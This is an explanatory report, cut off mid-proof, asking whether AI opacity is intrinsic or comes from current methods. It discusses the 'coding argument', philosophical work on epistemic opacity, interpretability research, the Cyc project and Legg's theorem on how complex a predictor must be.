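# Is the opacity of learned generalisation intrinsic to AI, or a feature of current methods?

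## The argument that opacity defines AI, and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as recognising a face, playing chess or holding a conversation. Most AI systems today are built with machine learning. Engineers give a computer many examples and a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers fit the examples, rather than writing out the steps the program should follow. The finished system often does well on cases outside the examples, and often nobody, including its makers, can explain how. People call such a system a black box because they can see what goes in and what comes out, but not why one leads to the other.

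People disagree about whether this opacity comes from current methods or is intrinsic to AI. If it comes from current methods, other methods, or better tools for examining the current ones, could reduce it. An argument for the more pessimistic view, that opacity is intrinsic, comes up in debates about AI, including online exchanges over whether inscrutable systems were ever avoidable. The argument is that if people could see how a system extends its examples to new cases, they would write that rule as an ordinary program, and nobody would call the program AI. This report calls this the coding argument, and assessing it requires defining some terms first.

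### A rule written and a rule learned

A programmer writing a spam filter by hand might block any message that contains the word "prize" and lacks the word "meeting". The rule is crude, but it covers every possible message, and anyone who reads it can work out what the filter will do with a message the programmer never imagined.

Now suppose the programmer has no rule in mind, only two old messages. One contained "click" and "prize", and its recipient marked it as spam. The other contained "click" and "meeting", and its recipient kept it. The program gives each of the three words a number, adds up the numbers for the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above zero. All three numbers start at zero. The spam message scores zero and wrongly gets through, so the procedure adds one to the number for each of its words, which puts "click" and "prize" at one. The wanted message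 then scores one and the filter wrongly blocks it, so the procedure subtracts one from the number for each of its words, which leaves "click" at zero and "meeting" at minus one. The filter now gets both messages right, and the adjusting stops.

This adjusting is called training, and the numbers it produces are the weights, or parameters. Learned generalisation is the way a trained system handles inputs it was not trained on. This filter will block a message with "prize" alone but let through a message with both "prize" and "meeting", whose total is zero. Nobody chose to let the second message through. A filter that blocked every message containing "prize" would have fitted the two examples just as well, but it would have blocked that message. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) observe in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that any number of rules fit given data perfectly and disagree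 about cases outside it. Which of these rules the system learns depends on something other than the examples, in this case the training procedure and the starting values.

The three weights the filter learned amount to "block if 'prize' is present and 'meeting' is absent". This is exactly the rule that the first programmer wrote by hand, and anyone can read it.

Sterkenburg and colleagues set out the standard way of measuring generalisation. A classifier $h$ gives a label to every possible input. Its empirical error $L_S(h)$ is the share of the training examples $S$ that it gets wrong. Its true risk $L_D(h)$ is the probability that it mislabels a fresh case drawn from the same source $D$ as the examples. In their usage, the classifier generalises well when the gap $|L_D(h) - L_S(h)|$ is small, though a classifier with a small gap can still do badly on both the training examples and fresh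 cases. These definitions don't require anyone to know how $h$ works inside. Engineers estimate the true risk by counting mistakes on a test set of examples that they kept out of the training, so they can establish that a filter is right 99 times in 100 without knowing which words it relies on.

Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a mango at the Groningen market is good from its colour and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every possible mango is a point in a square, and every possible classifier is a region of that square. Whatever procedure found the region, a person can draw it on paper and see the whole rule. The same description fits image recognition, but a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and nobody can draw a region of that space.

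Most of the systems at issue are neural networks. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function that usually bends or cuts off part of the range. A network arranges many neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The numbers that the neurons produce for a particular input are called activations. They change with each input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training is over. Training works on the same principle as in the little filter, but in finer steps. A loss function scores how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score.

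A spam filter of this kind, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, two layers of 1,000 neurons and one output, has about eleven million weights. The word "prize" now has 1,000 weights instead of one, each connecting it to a neuron in the first layer, and its effect on each neuron depends on which other words are in the message. The engineers can inspect all eleven million weights, but this does little to help them understand how the filter classifies a message.

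In the coding argument, a system is opaque if people with full access to it still cannot say what rule it follows or predict from that rule what it will do. It is transparent if a person can state the rule and use it to predict the system's behaviour on new inputs. Transparency is easy to confuse with surveyability, which means being short enough for a person to grasp as a whole. Each line of a telephone directory is clear, but nobody can hold the whole directory in mind.

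### The argument in premises

The coding argument has no canonical author and no canonical text. Reconstructed from the way people use it, it has three premises.

1. People use learning where nobody can write down the rule for new cases.
2. Anyone who understood the learned rule could write it as ordinary code.
3. If people can write a rule as code, they do write it as code, and the result no longer counts as AI.

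The conclusion is that AI must be opaque. Suppose a system counts as AI and somebody understands its learned rule. By premise 2, that person could write the rule as code, and by premise 3, people would do so and the result would not count as AI. So as long as a system is AI, nobody understands how it generalises. The derivation does not use premise 1, which explains why learned systems exist and will matter more later.

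In premise 2, "ordinary code" has to mean code whose parts a programmer can follow. Every neural network is already code in one sense, since it consists of a short program that multiplies and adds, and a very long table of weights. If that counted, the premise would be trivial and having the code would show nothing about understanding. Even with the narrower definition, the premise does not account for degrees of understanding. Someone may know that a filter reacts to talk of money combined with urgency, and predict most of its decisions from that, without being able to write a program that matches it on the rest.

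The parts of the argument are older than current AI systems. Turing (1950) estimated that a program able to hold a conversation would need around a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people might finish it in fifty years. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", he wrote, and proposed writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and then teaching it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing contrasted this with using a machine for computation, where people aim for a clear picture of its state at every moment. His argument is close to the coding argument but differs in premise 1, because he proposed teaching to avoid the labour of writing the program by hand, which he considered possible.

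The stronger reason is that people could not write the rule however hard they tried. This idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces but cannot say how, so they cannot give a programmer the rule. A column in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main association of computer scientists, uses this tacit knowledge to explain why programs could reason and play chess long before they could recognise a cat. People had explicit knowledge of reasoning and chess to put into the programs. But the column is mostly a complaint that people also use learning where explicit rules exist, which counts against premise 1 as a description of practice. Researchers trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, a puzzle with simple and known rules, and practitioners reportedly convert written operating procedures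 into data so that a system can learn the procedures from it.

Premise 3 comes from a saying usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever has not been done yet. Route planning and reading printed text counted as AI while they were hard, but are now considered ordinary software. The saying is about whether machines can do a task, while the coding argument is about whether people understand how machines do it. The two can differ, since a network may do a task very well for years without anyone knowing how.

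Two more recent sources strengthened the case for learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision and found that in each, researchers gained for a while by building in their own knowledge of the subject, then lost to general methods that used far more computation for search and learning. Sutton advised building in only the methods that discover things, not what people have already discovered, because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had earlier called neural networks "Software 2.0". In a restatement that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says that people now write programs they "could never hope to write by hand" by specifying an objective and letting gradient descent search the space of programs for a network that meets it.

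Sutton's essay is about which methods perform best, so it only indirectly supports the argument that opacity defines AI, though it is sometimes taken as support. One of its main examples is the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, which Sutton says relied on massive search, with learning playing no big role. That program was made by hand, and people generally called it AI.

### A definition or a finding

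The conclusion of the coding argument can be read in two ways, and a good deal of its persuasiveness comes from moving between them.

If the claim that opacity defines AI is about the word "AI", it is true because speakers withhold the word from anything they understand. Nothing found inside a network could count against it. If somebody fully decoded a translation system, it would stop being AI even though it still translated exactly as before. People could use the word this way consistently, but few do. Histories of the field include the 1997 chess program and expert systems, whose rules people typed in. The larger problem is that a naming convention gives no reason to expect attempts at understanding to fail. Someone who wants to know whether a medical or legal system could be both capable and intelligible isn't helped by being told that such a system wouldn't be called AI.

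If the conclusion is a statement about systems, it is an empirical claim that people cannot come to understand the rule by which systems with the abilities of AI extend their examples to new cases. Research could show this to be false, though how hard that would be depends on which systems the claim covers. If it covers everything that learns, the three-weight spam filter already refutes it. If it covers only large networks trained by current methods, it may well be true, but it would leave open whether opacity is a feature of those methods. The version worth testing is about ability, and holds that any system that masters a task beyond what people can program will be opaque, however they obtained it.

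### Before training and after

On the empirical reading, the argument depends on premise 1, because premise 3 no longer includes the remark about what counts as AI. Premise 1 is that nobody could write the rule before training. The conclusion is about the time after training, when the rule exists in some form in a file that anyone with access can open. The argument therefore needs the further assumption that if nobody could write the rule before training, nobody can read it afterwards.

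That is not generally so, because searching for something and recognising it once found are different tasks. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trouble by hand, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check the answer in a minute. Similarly, a student may be able to follow the proof of a theorem that defeated everyone for a century. Training, on Karpathy's description, is a search.

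Polanyi's observation gives little reason to think the step still holds for neural networks, because it concerns people's access to their own skills. A person who recognises a face cannot inspect the brain connections involved, whereas researchers can inspect a network's connections repeatedly without harming it. Sutton offers a better reason: faces, languages and the rest of the world may be so complex that any rule that can handle them is enormously long. No one could survey such a rule, whether it was written in weights, code or English. If so, opacity is intrinsic to the tasks, and changing the method will not remove it. Alternatively, the rule may be manageable, but training scatters it over millions of weights because nothing in the loss function rewards legibility. In that case the opacity is a by-product of the method, and a different way of training, or a way of translating the result,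 should remove it.

Both reasons predict that nobody can read an average large network today, but they predict different results if somebody trains the network differently or studies it for long enough.

### What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers discussed opacity in computing before neural networks became the main focus. The discussion starts with Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulation. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises his view that a simulation is epistemically opaque because most of the steps between its initial and final states are not open to direct inspection, as there are more of them than a person can follow. Humphreys later made the notion explicitly relative to the agent. As Newman reports it, a process is essentially opaque to a cognitive agent when the agent, given the kind of agent it is, cannot know all the elements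 of the process that matter. A process that is opaque to a human being might therefore be transparent to something with a better memory and more time.

Writing a rule as code does not make its behaviour transparent, which is awkward for the coding argument. The simulations Humphreys had in mind are ordinary code, which physicists and engineers wrote from equations they knew. Climate modellers do not always understand why their own models succeed or fail at particular features of the climate. Doboszewski and Elder argue that simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy are opaque in the same way, and that this causes more trouble for astronomers than any machine learning they might add. Opacity alone cannot define AI, because climate models can be opaque without being AI.

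Philosophers disagree about how much of this opacity is due to human limits. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, a reply by Newman, blames developers who neglected good software engineering and ended up with programs that nobody could maintain. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues almost the opposite, that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people involved. Newman's diagnosis fits sprawling hand-written programs better than trained networks, whose weights can be unreadable even when the surrounding code is short and tidy.

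Opacity can also be classified by its source. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, named three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. First, companies and states keep their systems secret. Second, most people lack the technical training to read a program. Third, machine learning at the scale that makes it useful has characteristics that prevent inspection. The coding argument is about the third source, which would remain even if every system were published and everyone had the training to read it.

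Even then, it matters what the experts don't know. Doboszewski and Elder describe Florian Boge's distinction between opacity about what a network has learned and opacity about how it learns. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) make a similar distinction between prediction opacity (nobody knows which patterns in the world the finished network encodes) and learning opacity (nobody understands how the weights evolved during training). They also make the most direct recent case that some opacity will remain.

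Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, the kind of model physicists use for weather or planetary motion. The state of the system is the list of weights, the training procedure moves it from one state to the next, and the training data serve as the environment. They find three properties in this system that make natural systems hard to understand. First, small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences later, as with a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof. Second, each adjustment depends on the current weights and also changes them, which creates feedback. Third, the course of training is sensitive to the data. Networks learn through these properties, so removing them would change how networks learn. Stein and Raidl therefore conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible.

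The conclusion is plausible for learning opacity, but applying it to the coding argument takes more work, because Premise 2 concerns only the finished network. A researcher might work out exactly what that network computes and still be unable to say why training arrived at that solution and not another. Stein and Raidl expect progress on understanding the learning process to help explain the finished network, but understanding the process depends less on understanding the network.

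A further theoretical question is why training so often finds rules that work on new data. Large networks can fit their training examples perfectly and still do well on new ones, which is not what classical statistics would lead us to expect. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that current explanations, which appeal to a built-in bias towards simple solutions, still lack a theorem connecting that kind of simplicity with success. A complete answer would explain why networks in general can be trusted to generalise, but it might not reveal the rule inside any particular network.

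### The case against inscrutability

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, reject what they call the "received view" among researchers on explainable AI. That view treats opacity as an intrinsic property of machine learning, resulting from its complexity and from parts that do not stand for anything recognisable. They object that whether a system is opaque depends on who is asking and for what purpose. Neuroscientists who study vision find deep networks more transparent than hand-written rules, because a network shows how something built like a brain could carry out the task. A biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a short decision tree just as opaque as a network, since neither reveals the mechanism in the cell. The objection is fair, so a claim about opacity has to name the purpose. The coding argument already has a fixed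 purpose, which is to state the rule that the system follows and to predict from it what the system will do. For that purpose the decision tree is transparent, even if it does not explain the disease.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, goes further and argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. People build systems for a purpose and judge them fit for it before using them, so somebody always has reasons for believing the system is adequate, and others can demand and examine those reasons. People can understand a system through its design and goals, or through its inputs, outputs and effects, without following its mechanism. When a system baffles the people it affects, Kroll regards this as a choice and an exercise of power by those who control it. Complexity does not excuse them, since aircraft are complex and their makers still give robust guarantees of safety. A lender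 can see that a model should be rejected if it has learned to judge applicants by the quality of their clothes, without needing to trace its weights.

This is a strong argument about responsibility, but a weaker reply to the coding argument. The coding argument is about mechanism, and Kroll grants that learning technologies are generally hard to understand at that level. People who know a system's purpose and record still cannot tell how it will treat a case unlike any in the record. Doboszewski and Elder likewise defend the use of black boxes, arguing that people can establish a method's reliability from its results if independent methods are available to check them. Turing's teacher, who can predict the pupil fairly well with little idea of what goes on inside it, is in the same position. These are all reasons to think that opacity is tolerable in many settings, but the systems remain opaque.

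### Reading a network after training

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out a trained network's computation from its weights and activations. Researchers feed the network many inputs, record the activations and look for features, which are patterns in the activations that represent something nameable, such as a language or a topic. They then look for circuits, small parts of the network that each carry out one identifiable piece of computation. To test an account of the computation, they suppress or alter the relevant activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. One difficulty is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so individual neurons don't each have a single meaning. The field directly tests the coding argument's step from before training to after, because it tries to read computation that nobody wrote.

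### Which case tests which premise

Nine cases test the argument. Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that people have been typing in since 1984, bears on premise 1 because it shows how far a determined attempt to write the rules by hand can get. Legg's theorem bears on Sutton's reason for the step from before training to after, because it concerns how short a powerful sequence-predicting program can be.

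The clearest test of premise 3 is Stockfish, a chess engine whose developers replaced readable code for judging positions with a neural network. Rule lists for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend test the premise with the opposite kind of case, because machine learning produced them from data, yet anyone can read them.

Two small networks provide a test of premise 2, because researchers can check whether people can read what training produced. Researchers have decoded one, which learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The other finds the second-largest number in a list, and no one has yet fully explained how, although any beginner can program the task. If a network can be opaque even when the rule is trivial to write, then opacity does not depend on premise 1. Three other systems, MIPS, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, use learning or search to produce ordinary program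 code. They provide a test of premises 2 and 3 together, because one can ask whether people understand the code and whether they still call the work AI.

Weight-sparse transformers, language models trained with most of their weights held at zero, are a test of whether the opacity comes from the training method. Anthropic's large language model Claude, whose abilities nobody knows how to program by hand, is a test of the empirical conclusion.

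## Cyc: writing the knowledge by hand

Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is the longest-running attempt to write down common sense by hand. Its staff enter everyday knowledge in a form a program can reason with. If they could enter enough for a machine to cope with ordinary life, premise 1 would be false for common sense, the kind of knowledge for which it looks most secure.

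Lenat had earlier written two programs meant to make discoveries on their own. The first, AM, began in 1976 with 115 concepts from set theory and some 250 rules of thumb. It arrived at ideas such as the prime numbers, then got stuck in trivial arithmetic. Its successor also ran out of things to find. *Cyc* (Liu, 2025), a history of the project drawn from archives, reports that Lenat concluded a program can learn only what is close to the knowledge it already has. People would therefore have to enter a very large stock of common sense first. After that, Lenat expected the program to learn by reading ordinary text, and eventually by running experiments.

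The team planned to encode encyclopedia articles, but soon decided to encode the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. For example, Lenat (1995) notes that people have to be awake to eat and can't remember things that haven't happened yet, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. Such knowledge is close to Polanyi's tacit knowledge, and Cyc's staff, many of them trained philosophers, spent decades trying to put it into words.

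### Assertions, rules and an inference

The staff write in a language called CycL, in which each statement is a list in brackets with the relation first. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021), a sales document from the company that took over the project in 1995, includes this one:

`(genls Dog PartiallyTangible)`

Here `genls` means that everything of the first kind is also of the second kind, so dogs are at least partly tangible. A rule has a condition and a consequence, and uses question marks for variables. One of Liu's examples, slightly simplified, is:

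`(implies (isa ?X CanadianProvince) (geopoliticalSubdivision Canada ?X))`

In English, if something is a Canadian province, then it is a political subdivision of Canada. Suppose a user asks whether Manitoba is a subdivision of Canada, and nobody has entered that fact. The program searches for a rule whose conclusion matches the question and finds this one. It substitutes Manitoba for the variable, then checks whether Manitoba is a Canadian province. Somebody has entered `(isa Manitoba CanadianProvince)`, so the answer is yes, and the program can print the statements it used. If Canada gained a province, one new entry would let the program generalise to it using the same rule, which a person wrote and anyone can read.

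Most of Cyc's statements are true only by default. For example, birds fly, but penguins and birds with broken wings don't. When statements conflict, the program collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. If neither side is stronger, it accepts neither the conclusion nor its opposite. Every statement also belongs to a context, which the staff call a microtheory. Cycorp's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of Bart Simpson, who is a schoolboy in one microtheory and a cartoon character in another.

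Some of the rules apply to very different cases. One is that narrowing a channel raises the pressure upstream, which Cycorp has used for oil pipelines, blood vessels, road traffic and drinking straws. Another is that a part can generally be removed from an object only once. This rule helped interpret a query at the Cleveland Clinic for patients who had appendectomies "in 2016 and 2017". No patient could have lost an appendix in both years, so the "and" had to mean "or". A plain database search would have applied the "and" literally and found nobody.

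### What forty years of entries achieved

Lenat's 1995 article, *CYC*, reported a person-century of work and about a million handwritten axioms covering some 100,000 concepts. By 2021 Cycorp counted more than 25 million rules and assertions and 1.5 million concepts, and put the effort at over 2,000 scientist-years and $250 million. From every figure the company had made public, Liu arrived at 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. At 2,000 working hours a year, Liu's figures come to about eight minutes per assertion.

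The program never reached the stage of learning by reading. Around 1990 the team expected to have entered enough knowledge for this by 1995. In 2001 Lenat predicted 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as he thought an ordinary person has. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the system was ready for use, but in 2021 Cycorp still wrote that no AI could read and understand unrestricted text. Liu searched the literature for English sentences that Cyc had translated into CycL and found four, all simple. Neural networks trained on raw text have since learned to handle ordinary language without anyone entering everyday facts by hand.

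Cyc did find customers. Cycorp says that at the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc cut the time between a researcher's first question and an acceptable answer from two weeks to between two and five minutes. The company also describes systems that monitored oil production and advised on hospital staffing. Liu regards these as conventional expert systems of a kind that larger software companies also sell. Former employees quoted by Liu suspected that much of the useful output came from algorithms programmers had written for each customer, rather than from Cyc's store of common sense. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Cycorp kept most of its work secret and Liu found no results on public benchmarks. The project continues, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025).

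This is fairly good evidence for premise 1, though it changes what the premise means. The staff could write down almost any single piece of common sense once they had noticed it, but they could not notice all of it, or list all the exceptions, in a feasible amount of time. That is closer to Turing's worry about the labour of programming than to Polanyi's about knowledge that is hard to put into words. The evidence comes from one company with around a hundred employees and one logical language, so a different design might have gone further. But Cycorp achieved far less than a single large language model does, after spending a sum of the same order as the cost of training one.

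### Reading the Cyc that exists

Cycorp's main selling point is that a user can always see how Cyc reached an answer. Lenat and Marcus (2023) make the same case at more length in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They say that a person can inspect all the reasoning behind an answer and look up where the knowledge used in each step came from. The reasoning can run to hundreds or thousands of steps, but a user who doubts one step can check it alone. Nobody can get a similar explanation from the weights of a large neural network.

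However, explaining an answer after it appears is easier than predicting it, and transparency, as the coding argument uses the term, includes prediction. In the project's early years, Cyc inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. Somebody had entered that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but nobody had thought to enter that a statue has to keep roughly its shape. Each statement behind the mistake was plain, and the mistake is easy to understand once pointed out, but the people who wrote those statements did not predict it.

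Cyc's answers depend on its reasoning programs as well as its statements. A general-purpose reasoning program runs far too slowly in a language that can express anything people can say in English. Cycorp therefore built over 1,100 specialised programs, each with its own way of storing the knowledge, which pass parts of a problem to one another. By Liu's account, the most general of them was so slow that by 2007 the staff had noticed the whole system ran faster without it, and in 2010 they switched it off for good. Someone who had read every statement would still not know whether Cyc would reach a conclusion, because that can depend on which program handles the question and how long the user lets it run.

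By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them fifty levels down in the hierarchy, and a trained specialist could take several minutes to choose the right one for a new statement. One former employee recalled spending whole days scrolling through systems that did much the same thing, written twenty years apart, with no sign of which still worked. The neglect of software engineering that Newman complained about explains some of this. Better engineers could have removed the duplicates, but Cyc would still have contained tens of millions of statements.

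### Whether the world is to blame

In August 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considered what a finished version of such a system would look like. He asked whether the programmers of a generally intelligent machine would write facts such as "tires are usually black" directly into its source code. If they did, the code would be too long and tangled for anyone to understand, because there are many types of tire, some are not black, and the black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. If they left such facts out, the code would need a learning algorithm to pick them up. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model that people commonly call inscrutable.

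Using far fewer parameters would not help either. Byrnes considers 175,000, few enough that somebody might conceivably study them one at a time. An average adult has a vocabulary of about 20,000 words, so this would leave fewer than nine parameters per word to encode everything the adult knows about tires, kings and peanut butter.

The argument shows that no complete store of everyday knowledge can be surveyable, but it is less convincing as an argument that such a store must be opaque. A reader who wants to know how the code treats muddy tires can look up the entry on tires. Looking up one entry is not enough when the answer depends on many entries together, as it did with the statue. Byrnes's example does not show how often that would happen, which would depend on how the programmers had organised the code.

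The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn had already argued in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that the difficulty comes from what a model has to represent. The title refers to a common name for neural networks, which store their weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. 1a3orn asks readers to imagine another kind of model that learns from all human text and predicts it as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, and thinks its insides would obviously be no simpler. People write about everything that exists, and about things that don't exist or couldn't, so any model that predicts their writing has to represent all of that in some form.

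In support, 1a3orn points out that researchers had fully decoded some small networks trained on simple tasks, and had found single neurons in larger ones that responded to Catholicism or to Pokémon. If matrices were inherently unreadable, these efforts should have failed. 1a3orn adds that the known alternatives would be harder to interpret. A brain also learns from examples, but its cells fire at irregular times, and even the strength of one connection is hard to measure.

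Nobody has built the rival model that would test the prediction. There is also evidence against the wider claim that deep learning has little or nothing to do with opacity. The network that finds the second-largest number in a list remains unexplained even though its task is trivial, so at least some opacity comes from training. 1a3orn does not think the rest of the opacity is permanent, and compares the weights to the astronomer Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, which looked like a mass of figures until Johannes Kepler found the laws behind them. On this view, a complicated world makes a model hard to read at first, which is a weaker conclusion than the coding argument needs.

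### What the labels do

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that systems like Cyc don't have much of an advantage to begin with. The example is a small causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The season affects how much it rains and how often people turn on the sprinkler. Rain and sprinkler each make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. These labels make the graph easy to follow, but the computer's calculations don't use them. The same graph could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If a programmer replaces every label with a random string, the program behaves the same, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about.

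Wentworth thinks the purpose of interpretability research is to work out what a variable inside a model corresponds to in the world, and that naming the variable does not achieve this. A node labelled "tree" may or may not respond to trees, and checking is as hard as it would be for a neuron. Wentworth even considers it somewhat lucky that neural networks succeeded, because their makers are at least not misled by names.

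Lenat's program AM put together the concept of prime numbers under a label like "concept-421". Lenat inspected the concept, recognised it, and gave it the name "prime numbers". The statue in Cyc had the opposite problem, because its name was familiar but the concept lacked part of the familiar meaning.

Wentworth's argument applies less well to knowledge that people write by hand. The person who chose the word "statue" also wrote the statements that use it, so the word is a decent guide to what that person meant, even where the statements fall short. The concepts in a learned model have no writer whose meaning a word could reflect. Lenat always meant Cyc to gain most of its knowledge by reading, so the finished system would have been largely learned, and some of its concepts might have been no better named than AM's.

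Byrnes agrees with much of this but objects to the title. Byrnes thinks a probabilistic program could plausibly solve some problem with far fewer unlabelled parameters than a neural network would need. If the program needs 5 and the network needs 5,000, the program is clearly easier to understand, with or without labels. If the program needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion, the program may still be easier in some technical sense, but nobody will understand either. Byrnes would have preferred a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too. People think of such systems as readable because today's examples are small. Byrnes expects that one with general intelligence would have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data, and that being told node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with weight 0.034 would not help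 anyone understand it.

The comparison is based on the number of parameters, not how they fit together. Several people who replied to Byrnes in 2025 thought the arrangement mattered more. One reply suggested that people might have hoped for a learning algorithm that stores what it learns as separate concepts in a known format, each with a known function. Even with a billion concepts, people could look up any one and see how the system uses it, whereas a trillion weights with no such divisions give them nowhere to start.

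### Restricting how a system is built

The replies attribute a view of this kind to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who regards the turn to inscrutable networks as an avoidable mistake. According to them, Yudkowsky never expected programmers to type in facts like the colour of tires. The system would learn such facts, but its designers would know how it formed beliefs, stored them, and used them to choose actions. They could then prove things about the whole system without reading what it had learned.

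One defence of this view comes from computer security. Engineers who need a secure program restrict how they write it from the start, rather than trying to secure an arbitrary program afterwards. For example, if a programmer uses only loops that count down from a fixed number, the program must stop, and a reader can be sure of that without knowing what it computes. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Similarly, a programmer can easily avoid putting in a back door, but may be unable to tell whether a downloaded program has one. So even if nobody can make sense of 175 billion weights after training, it may still have been possible to train a system whose contents made sense.

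Cyc is an example of restricted construction. Its users can trace any answer because the designers made the program keep the justification for every statement. This holds for all 25 million statements, including those that nobody now at the company has read. The designers also concluded that they could not keep the whole store consistent, so they settled for consistency within each microtheory. These guarantees concern how the program reasons, and they did not stop it from drawing a false conclusion about the statue. Similarly, a known format for concepts would not by itself answer Wentworth's question of what each learned concept refers to.

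A more modest proposal in the same discussion was to require only that people be able to read the system's goals, which would be stored separately from its picture of the world. The picture itself could be unreadable. But a goal has to refer to things in the world. Someone who wanted the system to protect human beings would have to find its concept of a human being among the unreadable parts, and that concept might differ from the ordinary one in important ways. Current language models also lack this separation, since one network holds whatever knowledge and goals they have.

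The other doubt is whether hand-written rules can perform well enough. One critic in the discussion argued that real-world intelligence takes in large amounts of numerical data, such as the pixels of an image, weighs many pieces of evidence, and outputs probabilities. The critic concluded that anything that does this well will look much like a giant matrix. Sutton's review of the field also counts against hand-written rules. Yet the critic's argument shows only that a capable system needs a great many weights, not that every weight has to be tangled up with all the others. Researchers are testing whether that tangling is necessary by training networks with most of the weights held at zero.

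Cyc can't settle whether learned generalisation has to be opaque, because people entered its knowledge by hand in a readable format and the program never learned to do this itself. Cole Wyeth argued in 2025 that learning systems designed to be transparent tend to become black boxes. A theorem by Shane Legg implies that a program that can predict complicated sequences has to be complicated itself, which may be part of the reason.

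## Legg's theorem: why a strong predictor cannot be simple

Cyc is huge partly because people entered its facts one at a time. A program that works out the facts for itself might be shorter, but there is a limit to how short it can be. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that a program able to learn every pattern up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. This is the nearest thing to a proof of Sutton's view that any rule able to handle the world would be enormously long.

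### Complexity as the length of a program

In Legg's setting, a program called the predictor receives an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time, and uses the bits so far to guess the next one. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and considers only sequences that some program could generate.

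The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence $\omega$, written $K(\omega)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. The sequence 010101... has very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A sequence of a million coin tosses, recorded as bits and followed by zeros forever, almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the tosses. The choice of programming language changes these figures by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the sequence. The complexity of a predictor $p$, written $K(p)$, is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as $p$.

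A complex sequence doesn't always need a complex predictor. A program that always guesses 0 learns the coin-toss sequence, after about half a million mistakes. Legg wanted to know whether a short program could learn all sequences up to some high complexity. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff devised a method that is ideal in theory. It considers every program that could have produced the bits so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) report in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that the method's total error, suitably measured, is at most the number of bits a teacher would need to tell it the truth. But no computer can carry it out exactly, so Legg looked for a computable method that was nearly as general and just as elegant.

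### A sequence that defeats its predictor

No such method exists, because for any predictor we can build a sequence by always choosing the opposite of its guess. For example, the predictor might guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

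The sequence begins 10101 and keeps alternating forever. The pattern is obvious, but this predictor gets every bit wrong. A programmer could add a check for alternation so that the predictor learns this sequence, but the same construction would then produce another sequence that the improved predictor fails to learn.

The sequence $\omega$ is hardly more complex than the predictor $p$. A program can generate $\omega$ by running $p$ on the bits so far and printing the opposite of its guess. This adds a few lines of code to the predictor, say $c$ bits, and $c$ is the same for every predictor, so $K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$.

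Now suppose that $p$ can learn every sequence whose complexity is at most $n$. It can't learn the sequence built to defeat it, so that sequence must have a complexity above $n$. Putting the two together gives

$$n < K(\omega) \le K(p) + c,$$

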